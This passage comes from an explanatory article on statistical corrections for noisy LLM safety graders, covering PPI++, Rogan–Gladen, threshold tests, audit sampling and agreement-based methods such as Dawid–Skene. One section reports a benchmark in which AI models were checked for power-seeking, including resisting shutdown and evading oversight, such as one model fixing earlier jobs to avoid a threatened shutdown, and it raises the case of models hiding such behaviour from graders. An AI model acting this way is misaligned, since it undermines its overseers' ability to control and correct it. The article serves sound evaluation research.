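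Harmful responses are also slow to find. At a harm rate of 4%, people must read an average of 25 random responses to find one. Searching only the responses the grader flagged is quicker, but every harmful response found that way is one the grader caught, so the grader's measured sensitivity will be 100% even if it misses many others. Researchers can instead take harmful responses from an older labelled set, if the grader's error rates are the same on that set.

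Correcting a flagged rate for grader errors can make it less accurate. If 4% of responses are harmful, a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% flags 4.2% of responses, because its misses and wrong flags almost cancel. A correction based on 200 safe responses has a standard error of about 0.85 points, several times the 0.2-point error it is meant to remove. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner that found the same problem in disease surveys. However, evaluators can only tell that the raw rate is nearly right if they already have good estimates of the grader's error rates.

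### Subtracting the average error

Another approach avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the flagged rate over the whole evaluation and subtracts the grader's average error on a random labelled sample:

θ = p − (wrong flags − misses)/m,

where m is the number of labelled responses. Suppose people label 500 random responses from the running example and the sample is perfectly typical. It contains 20 harmful responses, of which the grader flagged 16 and missed 4, and 480 safe ones, of which it wrongly flagged 24. The average error is (24 − 4)/500, or 4%, and subtracting it from 8% gives a harm rate of 4%. The method needs no assumption about what kind of errors the grader makes. It does need the labelled responses to be a random sample of the ones in the evaluation.

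A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader a weight λ between zero and one. The estimate starts from the share of harmful responses in the labelled sample, then adds λ times the difference between the flagged rate in the whole evaluation and the flagged rate in the sample. If the grader flagged 9% of the sample but 8% of the whole evaluation, the sample probably contains slightly too many harmful responses, so the estimate comes down a little. Setting λ to zero ignores the grader, and setting it to one gives the original method. The best weight, 0.39 in the example, depends on how closely the grader's verdicts track the labels.

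*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction and proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance unless the grader is perfect. It also proves that PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance any standard estimator can reach with these data. The paper's variance formulas give the following margins of error for the running example, with 500 randomly sampled labels and a very large evaluation.

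| Method | 95% margin of error on a harm rate of 4% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.0 points |
| The 500 human labels alone | ±1.7 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±1.4 points |

The first two methods do worse than using the labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to measure the grader's error rates, and does not use the fact that 20 of 500 random responses were harmful. Prediction-powered inference uses that fact but gives the grader's verdicts too much weight. Only PPI++ improves on the labels alone, by about as much as 200 extra labels would.

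Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction cannot do so at any harm rate unless both are above about 85%. At a harm rate of 5%, both must reach about 96%, and at 1%, both must exceed 99%. None of the seven graders the researchers tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

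Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict the votes and used a random 10% of the real votes as labels. The quantity being estimated must lie between 0 and 1, yet the 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 0.76 to 0.96 wide. Prediction-powered inference gave widths of 0.35 to 0.44, and PPI++ gave 0.27 to 0.30. These graders were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and probably added very little. A simple interval from the labelled votes alone would have been narrower, at about 0.24 to 0.26, even though each comparison had only 41 to 49 of them.

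One can check in advance whether a grader is worth using from ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. PPI++ can reduce the variance by at most a fraction ρ², which it achieves with unlimited verdicts. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) suggests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a grader is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. In the example, ρ² is 0.29, which falls between these thresholds. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

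Both rules need care when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 4%, a random sample of 15 responses contains no harmful ones more than half the time. ρ² also falls as harm becomes rarer, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. With the error rates that Gao measured for the HarmBench classifier, ρ² is 0.66 when 45% of responses are harmful, as in Gao's set, but only 0.16 when 4% are. A grader that passes Arawjo's test on a balanced benchmark can therefore fail it on an evaluation where harm is rare.

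The Rogan–Gladen correction does have one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which is that it can still work when the labelled sample and the evaluation have different harm rates. Suppose the labelled sample comes from an older benchmark where half the responses are harmful. The grader misses 20% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, so on average its flagged rate is 7.5 percentage points too low. Prediction-powered inference would add 7.5 points to the evaluation's flagged rate of 8% and report a harm rate of 15.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 4%, because it takes only sensitivity and specificity from the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations where the calibration sample and the evaluation had different rates. It holds only if the grader's error rates are the same in both sets, which is doubtful when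 the target model changes, as a later section explains.

So when people can label a random sample of the evaluation itself, PPI++ is a better choice than the Rogan–Gladen correction, which is mainly useful when they can't.

### Putting bounds on the error rates

With few labels, the estimated error rates can be implausible, which can distort the estimated harm rate. Shen and colleagues limit the error rates to a set range to prevent this.

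Maximum likelihood picks the combination of harm rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes the six observed counts most probable. Four of the counts come from the labelled responses (harmful or safe, and flagged or passed) and two from the unlabelled ones (flagged or passed). Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples this method does exactly as well as PPI++ with the best weight. Shen and colleagues use the same method but allow only sensitivities and false positive rates within set bounds.

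The bounds could come from outside the labelled sample, such as from the grader's record on earlier evaluations. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues calculate them from the sample itself, as ranges that contain the true rate with 75% probability. If the grader flagged 16 of 20 harmful responses and 24 of 480 safe ones, the search would cover sensitivities from roughly 67% to 87% and false positive rates from roughly 4% to 6%. More labels would narrow these ranges.

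A 75% range misses the true rate one time in four, so the method adds some bias but reduces variance. Shen and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the error rates are fixed at guessed values. The variance shrinks as data accumulate, but the bias from a wrong guess does not, so a slightly wrong guess helps in small samples and hurts in large ones. They also show that an error in the false positive rate biases the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, or 24 times as much when the harm rate θ is 4%. Anyone who sets bounds by judgement should therefore be most careful about the false positive rate.

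The gains are modest. In one experiment, Llama 3.3 70B graded responses from Alpaca-7B, an old and fairly unsafe model, using the public dataset SafeRLHF. The bounds reduced the mean squared error of the estimated harm rate by around 9% compared with the best existing methods, about the same improvement as 10% more labels would give. On a set of toxic online comments, the reduction was also up to 9%. Grouping responses by the grader's confidence and estimating error rates separately for each group increased the reduction on SafeRLHF to over 30% when labels were scarce, probably because the grader's error rates differ between easy and hard responses.

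Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers fixed guesses, not ranges calculated from the same labels that the search then uses. The experiments suggest that this reuse does little damage. With only the bounds and no labels, one can still calculate a range of possible harm rates, but not a single estimate.

### Testing whether harm is below a limit

Before a release, for instance, a developer may only need to know whether the harm rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) design a statistical test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The test assumes that the harm rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the verdicts would be very surprising in that case. They aim to keep the chance of certifying a model over the limit to at most 5%, or another level the user sets.

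The test converts the limit on the harm rate into a cutoff for the flagged rate. With a limit of 5%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, a model exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.75%. The test then lowers this cutoff to allow for chance variation in the verdicts and in the estimated error rates. With 10,000 verdicts and the 500 labels from the running example, the cutoff falls to about 7.0%. The example model fails because its flagged rate is 8%, although the best estimate of its harm rate is 4%.

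If the error rates were known exactly, the cutoff would be about 8.3% and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "oracle gap", and they found it in every practical method they compared. When the error rates are estimated, a model would need a true harm rate of about 2.6% to have an even chance of passing. If the test used only the 500 labels and ignored the grader, a rate of about 3.4% would be enough.

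The test does better when harm is common and the grader is accurate. In their main illustration, Feng and colleagues set the limit on the harm rate at 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 grader verdicts. Their formula implies that, when the true harm rate is at the limit, using a grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity would cut the standard error of the estimated rate from 4.3 percentage points to 2.5. Using a grader with 80% for both would raise it to 6.7. Their experimental results on toxic comments, hate speech and SafeRLHF matched the theory's predictions of when the grader helps.

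Tests based on prediction-powered inference were better than Feng and colleagues' test at certifying models that really were below the limit. Feng and colleagues accept this disadvantage because their test provides the grader's error rates, which help in choosing a grader. The error rates are worth calculating for that purpose, but a developer could do so and still base the certification decision on the more powerful test.

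### Choosing which responses to label

All these methods assume that the labelled responses are a random sample, or at least represent the rest. Many audits instead check only the flagged responses. This measures precision, the share of flags that are correct, and multiplying it by the flagged rate gives only a minimum for the harm rate. In the example, the grader flags 8% of responses and 40% of those flags are correct, so at least 3.2% of responses are harmful. Any harmful responses the grader missed are among the 92% it didn't flag.

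A better audit takes random samples from both groups and adds up the harm in each:

θ = p × (harmful share of flagged responses) + (1 − p) × (harmful share of passed responses).

In the example this is 8% × 40% + 92% × 0.87%, or 3.2% + 0.8%. The two samples need not be proportional to the sizes of the groups, as long as the auditor knows how large each group is. A random sample of 500 would contain about 40 flagged responses and 460 passed ones. But a flagged response could be either harmful or safe, whereas a passed one is almost always safe, so each label on a flagged response gives more information. The margin of error is smallest, at ±1.1 points, with about 157 flagged and 343 passed responses. PPI++ on a random sample gives ±1.4 points. Without a grader, people would have to label about 1,240 random responses to reach ±1.1 points.

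The estimate of missed harm still depends on very few cases. The 343 passed responses would contain about three misses on average, and each one found adds 0.27 points to the estimated harm rate. One time in twenty they would contain none, so finding no misses does not show that there are none. As a rule of thumb, if k randomly chosen passed responses contain no misses, one can be 95% confident that misses make up less than 3/k of all passed responses.

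Auditors can label a larger share of responses where they expect misses, for example among passed responses that a second grader flagged or that answer requests about weapons. They must then weight each label by one over the probability of choosing that response. If they read half of the suspicious passed responses and 1% of the rest, a miss in the first group counts as two and a miss in the second counts as 100. Chen and colleagues include the same weights in their general formula for cases where error rates vary with the type of response. The weighting works only if every response has some chance of selection. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gave responses that the first grader passed no chance of selection, so no weighting could recover the harmful ones among them. Very small probabilities are risky too, since one miss with a weight of 100 can dominate the estimate.

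### An audit of 51 flagged runs

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to a safety benchmark. They put seven frontier models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them routine maintenance jobs, for a total of 2,800 runs. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked each run for power-seeking, defined as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting shutdown beyond what the job required. For example, one model started fixing earlier failed jobs to avoid a threatened shutdown. The grader flagged 51 runs, or 1.8%.

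Two annotators read all 51 flagged runs and 51 randomly chosen passed runs. They agreed with 40 of the flags, rejected 11, and found no power-seeking in the passed runs. They then read more passed runs, without reporting how many, and again found none. Azarm and colleagues therefore assumed that all 2,749 passed runs were free of power-seeking. Under that assumption, sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 99.6%, and the corrected rates for the seven models ranged from 0% to 5.6%.

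The audit does establish the grader's precision, 40/51 or 78%. The annotators read every flagged run, so this figure has no sampling error, although it depends on their judgement.

The labelled sample establishes much less about misses. If 51 random passed runs contain no misses, the 95% upper limit on the share of passed runs that are misses is 5.7%, or about 155 of the 2,749 runs. The true rate of power-seeking could then be anywhere from 1.4% to 7.0%, and the grader's sensitivity anywhere from about 21% to 100%. The extra runs the annotators read would narrow these ranges, but by an unknown amount. To show that the grader caught at least half of the power-seeking, they would have had to read about 200 passed runs without finding a miss.

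Assuming that there were no misses also means that the correction has no effect. The formula returns a harm rate of 40/2,800, which is the number of confirmed flags divided by the number of runs. The confidence interval also leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, because the term for uncertainty about sensitivity is zero when the estimated sensitivity is exactly 100%.

The correction may even have made the estimates for individual models less accurate. It applies one specificity to all seven models, which lowers each model's rate by about 0.4 points, but wrong flags may well be more common for some models than others. Azarm and colleagues say that some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flagged behaviour was hallucination, in which the model invented new jobs for itself. The annotators had read every flagged run, so the confirmed flags could have been counted for each model instead.

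Other evidence about sensitivity comes from 40 further runs in which the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power. The grader flagged all 40, so it can recognise blatant cases. But this is weak evidence that it would catch a model that seeks power unprompted and hides it, which is the case that matters most. The researchers had also revised the prompt because the grader flagged too much, and that kind of change can increase misses.

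Azarm and colleagues list the assumption about the 2,749 runs among their limitations. If the annotators were right, power-seeking occurred in at least 40 runs, but the benchmark doesn't show that current models seek power in only about 1% of such tasks.

### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, any of these corrections can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This limit holds for any number of grader verdicts and any unbiased formula.

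The grader's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that agree with the ground truth. The target model's accuracy is its benchmark score, which on a safety benchmark is the share of its responses that are safe. The limit therefore applies whenever the grader's overall error rate is at least as high as the harm rate (and the grader is right at least half the time). It applies in the running example because the grader is right 94.4% of the time, while 96% of the responses are safe. As the target model gets safer, a grader has to be more accurate to avoid the limit.

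To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose that 4% of responses are harmful and the grader is wrong on 4%. The grader helps most when it misses nothing, so that all its errors are safe responses wrongly flagged as harmful. It then flags 8% of responses, and half of the flags are wrong. People no longer need to check the responses it passes. Each flagged response is equally likely to be harmful or safe, which gives a variance of 1/4, so the remaining variance is 8% × 1/4, or 0.02. Without the grader it was 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.04. The grader has therefore cut the variance by about half, which is the same as doubling the number of labels.

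Dorner and colleagues measured how many labels graders save in practice, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, a comparison of chatbot answers. The saving was almost always below a factor of two and often far below it, even for some graders stronger than the model they graded. The main exception was when the best models of 2024 graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Having the grader give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The theorem depends only on how the grader compares with the model it grades, and both are much better today.

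The limit assumes that every response is equally likely to be chosen for labelling. The audit that sampled more heavily from flagged responses made 500 labels as informative as about 1,240 chosen with equal probability, a factor of 2.5, although its grader was less accurate than the target. The gain can also exceed the limit if recognising harm is much easier than avoiding it, as it may be for blatant violations.

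Dorner and colleagues also give a limit for more accurate graders. If a grader makes ε times as many errors as the target model, with ε below one, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. A tenfold reduction therefore requires an ε of at most 0.2. If the target model gives a harmful response once in 1,000, the grader can be wrong at most once in 5,000.

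## Can agreement among graders stand in for labels?

All the corrections described so far need human labels. Running several graders over the same responses is usually much cheaper, and in 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each grader's error rate from the verdicts alone. Graders whose mistakes are unrelated agree mainly when they are right, so with three such graders one can calculate every error rate and the harm rate. But one can only partly tell from the verdicts whether the mistakes are unrelated. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested a basic version of the method on language models in 42 settings, and it underestimated the total error in all of them.

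### Three graders and no labels

The central assumption is conditional independence, which means that once we know a response's true label, one grader's error tells us nothing about another's. In symbols,

Pr(v₁, v₂ | Y) = Pr(v₁ | Y) × Pr(v₂ | Y),

where Y is the true label and v₁ and v₂ are the two verdicts. If one grader misses 20% of harmful responses and another misses 10%, both should miss 2% of them. Their verdicts will still agree far more often than chance, because both depend on the true label.

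The calculation is easiest if each grader is equally accurate on harmful and safe responses. Verdicts and true labels both take the value +1 for "harmful" and −1 for "safe". The product of a verdict and the true label is +1 when the grader is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product is a = 2 × accuracy − 1, so a grader with 90% accuracy has a = 0.8.

We can't compute a directly, because we don't know the labels. But we can multiply two graders' verdicts together, which gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Since Y² = 1, this product is the same as (v₁Y)(v₂Y). Under conditional independence its average is the product of the two separate averages, so c₁₂ = a₁a₂. A third grader gives two more equations, c₁₃ = a₁a₃ and c₂₃ = a₂a₃. Multiplying the equations for c₁₂ and c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels a₂ and a₃, leaving

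a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃).

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 78% of responses, 1 and 3 on 74%, and 2 and 3 on 71%. Subtracting the share of disagreements from the share of agreements gives c₁₂ = 0.56, c₁₃ = 0.48 and c₂₃ = 0.42. Then a₁ = √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8, and dividing c₁₂ and c₁₃ by a₁ gives a₂ = 0.7 and a₃ = 0.6. The graders' accuracies are therefore 90%, 85% and 80%.

### Rare harm and unequal errors

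This formula is of little use when harm is rare. Suppose 4% of responses are harmful and all three graders have a specificity of 95%. The formula gives an accuracy of 94.5% if their sensitivity is 80%, and 94.1% if it is only 50%. Nearly all the agreement is about safe responses, so the missed harm hardly affects the result.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, avoid this problem by using covariances, which measure how far two graders' verdicts move together after subtracting each grader's average. They prove that under conditional independence the covariance of any two graders is

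cov₁₂ = 4θ(1 − θ) × J₁ × J₂,

where J is again Youden's J, or sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The three-grader trick then works as before, with √(cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ / cov₂₃) equal to J₁ × 2√(θ(1 − θ)). The factor containing θ is the same for every grader, so this is enough to rank graders by J even if the harm rate is unknown.

Take three graders with different strengths, at a harm rate of 4%.

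| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 0.75 | 8.0% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 13.2% |
| C | 60% | 98% | 0.58 | 4.3% |

The covariances are 0.092 for A and B, 0.067 for A and C, and 0.071 for B and C. The formula gives scores of 0.29 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.23 for C, which rank the graders correctly. With more than three graders, one can arrange the covariances in a square table, or matrix, and find the grader scores whose pairwise products best reproduce it. Those scores form the matrix's leading eigenvector, which is why statisticians call these spectral methods.

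To turn the scores into error rates, one needs the harm rate. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, give formulas that simplify to

Se = p + (1 − θ)J and Sp = 1 − p + θJ,

where p is the grader's flagged rate. An error in the assumed harm rate matters a great deal here. If we assumed 8% instead of 4%, the same covariances would give grader A a sensitivity of 58% instead of 80%.

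Jaffe and colleagues show that three graders' verdicts can also give the harm rate, θ. For each response, they subtract each grader's average verdict from its verdict on that response and multiply the three differences. They then average these products over all responses. Dividing that average by √(cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ × cov₂₃) cancels the J's and leaves (1 − 2θ)/√(θ(1 − θ)), which depends only on θ. In the example the ratio is 4.69, and solving for θ gives 4%.

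If independence holds exactly, this method saves a lot of labeling. With 10,000 responses, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points on the harm rate and 6 points on grader A's sensitivity. People would have to label about 3,700 randomly chosen responses to measure that sensitivity as precisely. The advantage disappears as harm gets rarer. At a harm rate of 1%, the margin on A's sensitivity grows to 18 points, and at 0.1% it is wider than the range from 0% to 100%. Jaffe and colleagues warn that their formulas become unstable when nearly all items belong to one class. In their reported simulations, the rarer class always made up at least a fifth of the items.

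### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene's own method uses expectation-maximisation (EM). It usually starts by taking the majority verdict on each response as its label and calculating each grader's error rates against those labels. It then repeatedly updates the labels using the error rates, and the error rates using the new labels.

The expectation step calculates the probability w that each response is harmful, given its verdicts:

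w = θ∏Pr(vᵢ | harmful) / [θ∏Pr(vᵢ | harmful) + (1 − θ)∏Pr(vᵢ | safe)].

The symbol ∏ denotes a product with one term per grader. If a grader flagged the response, its term is Se in the harmful product and 1 − Sp in the safe one. If it passed the response, its terms are 1 − Se and Sp, respectively. Multiplying the terms is correct only if the graders' errors are conditionally independent.

The maximisation step recalculates the error rates, counting each response as partly harmful and partly safe:

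- θ = the average of w over all responses
- Seᵢ = (sum of w over responses that grader i flagged) / (sum of w over all responses)
- Spᵢ = (sum of 1 − w over responses that grader i passed) / (sum of 1 − w over all responses)

The algorithm stops when the numbers no longer change.

With graders A, B and C and 10,000 responses, the majority verdict would label about 425 as harmful when 400 really are. Measured against those labels, A's sensitivity appears to be 86%, which is too high because A's own verdicts helped decide the majority. A and B flag 162 responses that C passes. The majority verdict treats all of them as harmful, but the first expectation step gives each a 76% chance of being harmful. After enough rounds, this estimate settles at the true share of 71%, and A's estimated sensitivity settles at 80%.

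Each round raises the probability of the observed verdicts under the model or leaves it unchanged. The algorithm can still stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Parisi and colleagues therefore recommend starting from their spectral scores instead of the majority verdict.

### Two graders and two sets of responses

Two graders' verdicts on a single set of responses are not enough to estimate their error rates, because there are more unknowns than observations. The verdicts form four patterns (both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, neither flags), but the shares add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely. The five unknowns are the harm rate and two error rates for each grader. Graders A and B, for instance, flag 8% and 13.2% of responses, and both flag 3.4%. Two graders with sensitivities of 54% and 64% and specificities of 96.5%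 and 91.8% would produce the same figures at a harm rate of 8.9%.

| Design | Free observations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, one set of responses | 1 | 3 |
| Two graders, one set | 3 | 5 |
| Three graders, one set | 7 | 7 |
| Four graders, one set | 15 | 9 |
| Two graders, two sets | 6 | 6 |

The last row is a design that Siu Hui and Stephen Walter proposed in 1980 for medical tests. They applied two tests to two populations in which the disease was not equally common. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, adapt it to machine-learning classifiers. In each population, the share of responses that both graders flag is

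θ × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂),

with similar equations for the other patterns. A second population adds three observations but only one unknown, its harm rate, as long as the graders have the same error rates in both.

Jailbreak evaluations seem well suited to this because researchers often run the same requests with and without a jailbreak. Suppose 4% of responses to the plain requests are harmful and 20% of responses to the jailbreaks are. From the plain requests to the jailbreaks, the share of responses that grader A flags rises from 8% to 20%, the share that B flags rises from 13.2% to 26%, and the share that both flag rises from 3.4% to 14.8%. The true solution is the only one in which both graders are better than chance.

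However, jailbreaks may also make harm harder to recognise. Suppose A's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% on the jailbroken responses and B's falls from 90% to 70%. The equations assume that neither sensitivity has changed, so they estimate A's at 54%, lower than its true value in either set. They also give a harm rate of 8.9% for the plain requests, more than twice the true rate. All the estimates lie between 0% and 100%, so nothing would look wrong.

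When there is only one population, Slote and Lee suggest splitting it in two with a statistical clustering method. This could make the problem worse for safety evaluations, because groups with different harm rates, such as questions about weapons and questions about cooking, probably also differ in how hard they are to grade.

### What the verdicts can and cannot test

| Assumption | Can the verdicts test it? |
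|---|---|
| Most graders are better than chance | No |
| Errors are conditionally independent | Partly, with four or more graders |
| The property behind the agreement is harm | No |
| Harm rates differ between the two sets (Hui–Walter) | Yes, because otherwise each grader's flagged rate would be the same in both |
| Error rates are the same in both sets (Hui–Walter) | Partly, with more graders or more sets |

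We have to assume that graders are better than chance because every solution has a counterpart, with the true labels swapped, that fits the verdicts equally well. If we swap "harmful" and "safe" in the true labels but not in the verdicts, the harm rate changes from 4% to 96%, and grader A has a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 20%, but the predicted share of every verdict pattern stays the same. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses the Dawid–Skene method to find doubtful verdicts by language models, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority.

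Treating the graders' majority verdict as correct is usually safe, but not always. Zhang and Martinez had seven language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. None did better than chance on the harder questions without the reference answer, and a majority vote would probably have reached the wrong verdict.

Three graders usually aren't enough to test whether their errors are independent, because seven unknowns can fit seven observations exactly even when the assumption is false. In the first example, suppose shared mistakes raised c₁₂ from 0.56 to 0.70. The formula would give accuracies of 95%, 89% and 77% instead of 90%, 85% and 80%, and nothing in the results would reveal the error. Sometimes the formula gives an impossible accuracy, which is a warning. With c₁₂ = 0.80, c₁₃ = 0.60 and c₂₃ = 0.42, for example, grader 1 would have an accuracy of 103%.

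A fourth grader makes a real test possible. If errors are independent, the covariance formula implies that

cov₁₂ × cov₃₄ = cov₁₃ × cov₂₄ = cov₁₄ × cov₂₃,

because each product contains all four J's once. Differences too large to be chance show that some of the graders share errors. Another option is to solve for the harm rate with each of the four possible trios and check that the answers match. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) applies a three-classifier solution to all four trios in this way to detect when it is working.

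*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) proposes a stricter check. In a finite test, every true accuracy is a ratio of whole numbers, so if the graders' errors were exactly independent, the square root in the solution would be rational. An irrational root is evidence that the errors are not exactly independent. This check is too strict to be useful for deciding whether graders share a bias, because even graders with unrelated errors will, by chance, share slightly more or fewer of them than expected in any one test.

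Graders can pass a test of independence without measuring harm. Parisi and colleagues analyse what happens when some classifiers form a "cartel" that aims at a different target from the rest. The mixture is detectable because a single set of scores can no longer reproduce the covariances between classifiers. But if every classifier belonged to the cartel, this mismatch would disappear, and the method would estimate their accuracy on the cartel's target. Similarly, safety graders that all responded to alarming vocabulary could look very accurate.

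Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, points out that when two experts disagree, at least one must be wrong, but that complete agreement rules out nothing. If three graders gave identical verdicts on every response, the Dawid–Skene method would estimate that all three were perfect, even though they could equally well be wrong about the same responses.

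### Results with older classifiers

Parisi and colleagues tried their method on 17 real datasets from fields including medicine and finance, with 33 conventional machine-learning classifiers. They measured how accurate the combined verdicts were, not how accurately the method estimated each classifier's error rates. Where the classifiers' errors were roughly independent, starting EM from the majority verdict worked about as well as starting it from the spectral scores. On several datasets with many poor classifiers, the majority start led to bad solutions that the spectral start avoided. The spectral start did at least as well as the majority start even on datasets where many classifiers made identical errors on clusters of similar items.

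The Dawid–Skene method is more sophisticated than treating the majority verdict as correct, but it does not reliably give better estimates of error rates. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) compared estimates from both methods with the true error rates. In one test, four classifiers sorted noun phrases into 15 categories, and the Dawid–Skene estimates were about 15 times as far from the truth as the majority-based ones. In another, 11 classifiers matched brain scans to passages of a story, and the Dawid–Skene estimates were about a quarter closer to the truth than the majority-based ones.

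Their own method adds logical constraints. If the classifiers label a phrase as both a city and an animal, at least one of them must be wrong, which is evidence about their error rates that agreement alone can't provide. On two sets of categories with such constraints, the method's estimates were 36% and 41% closer to the truth than the majority's. Similar rules could apply to safety graders. A response cannot both refuse a request entirely and give working instructions for it, so if a refusal grader reports the first and a harm grader reports the second, at least one of them is wrong. Such a rule only helps with responses where the graders contradict each other.

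*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a comparison in which small sets of labels did better than agreement. The researchers combined automatic labelling rules, estimating each rule's accuracy either from labelled data or with the three-source formula derived above. With equal amounts of data, the labelled approach scored 71.8 on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, and the unlabelled one scored 64.8. Picking partners for the formula at random sometimes pairs sources that share errors. Taking the median estimate across every pair of partners raised the unlabelled score to 68.1. An evaluation with many graders could do the same, provided that most pairs don't share errors.

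### Results with language-model graders

Language models now often serve as the "observers" in these methods. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judge whether online comments were toxic. The majority verdict matched human labels 69% of the time. Weighting each model by error rates that EM estimated without labels, under the independence assumption, raised this to 72%. The same weighting added two points when the task was judging relevance and one point when it was judging summaries. A statistical model that allowed for shared errors reached 79% on toxicity, so independence was evidently a poor assumption for these graders.

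Some applications use too few graders to estimate error rates from agreement alone. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene method to two language models that classify comments in computer code. Two graders on one population are too few, as the count above shows for two classes, and the data fall further short with more classes. The researchers started the algorithm from 400 human labels and built in an assumption that the models are usually right. Both choices are sensible, but the estimated error rates depend on them as well as on the models' verdicts.

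*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) extends the covariance and three-way methods by adding hidden factors other than quality, such as a shared preference for long answers. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced the error of the combined verdicts by up to 26.8%. By default, the method assumes that quality is the hidden factor that accounts for the most shared variation. That assumption would be wrong if a group of safety graders shared a bias stronger than their ability to recognise harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking it with a small set of human ratings.

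Zhang and Martinez tested using several calls to one grader in place of several graders. Their seven models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 verdicts. The basic statistical model treats the ten calls as independent given the true label, but a grader tends to repeat its systematic errors. On the easier questions, ten calls gave only as much information as one or two independent calls.

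The model's 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepting an answer excluded the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. The model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, typically by 31 percentage points. It cannot distinguish a grader that gives the same wrong verdict ten times in a row from one that is never wrong.

Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between repeated calls, which requires at least five calls per item. This reduced the typical error in the estimated sum of the two error rates to 13 points. On the easier questions, about 90% of the intervals for wrong acceptances now contained the true rate, but they were 53 points wide on average. Even for the best graders, whose error rates added up to less than 20 points, the estimate was off by 10 points on average, which is too imprecise to correct a published harm rate.

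The share of correct answers was easier to estimate. When J was above 0.8, the estimate was off by less than three points on average, but when J was below 0.2, it was off by 34. For three settings with a J of about 0.16, labelling just five to seven items reduced the average error from 29 points to three. The researchers chose those items so that the mix of correct and incorrect answers was close to that of the whole set, so a random sample of the same size would help less. Even a few labels also show which group of responses is which, so the method no longer has to assume that the grader is better than chance.

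## What happens when several graders make the same mistakes?

The methods in the previous section treat agreement between graders as a sign that they are right. When graders make the same mistake, these methods count it as a correct verdict, so they usually underestimate error rates. Language models share many mistakes, at least on the tasks where researchers have measured this. More elaborate statistical models allow for shared mistakes, but two such models can fit the same verdicts equally well and imply different error rates.

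### Two graders that err together

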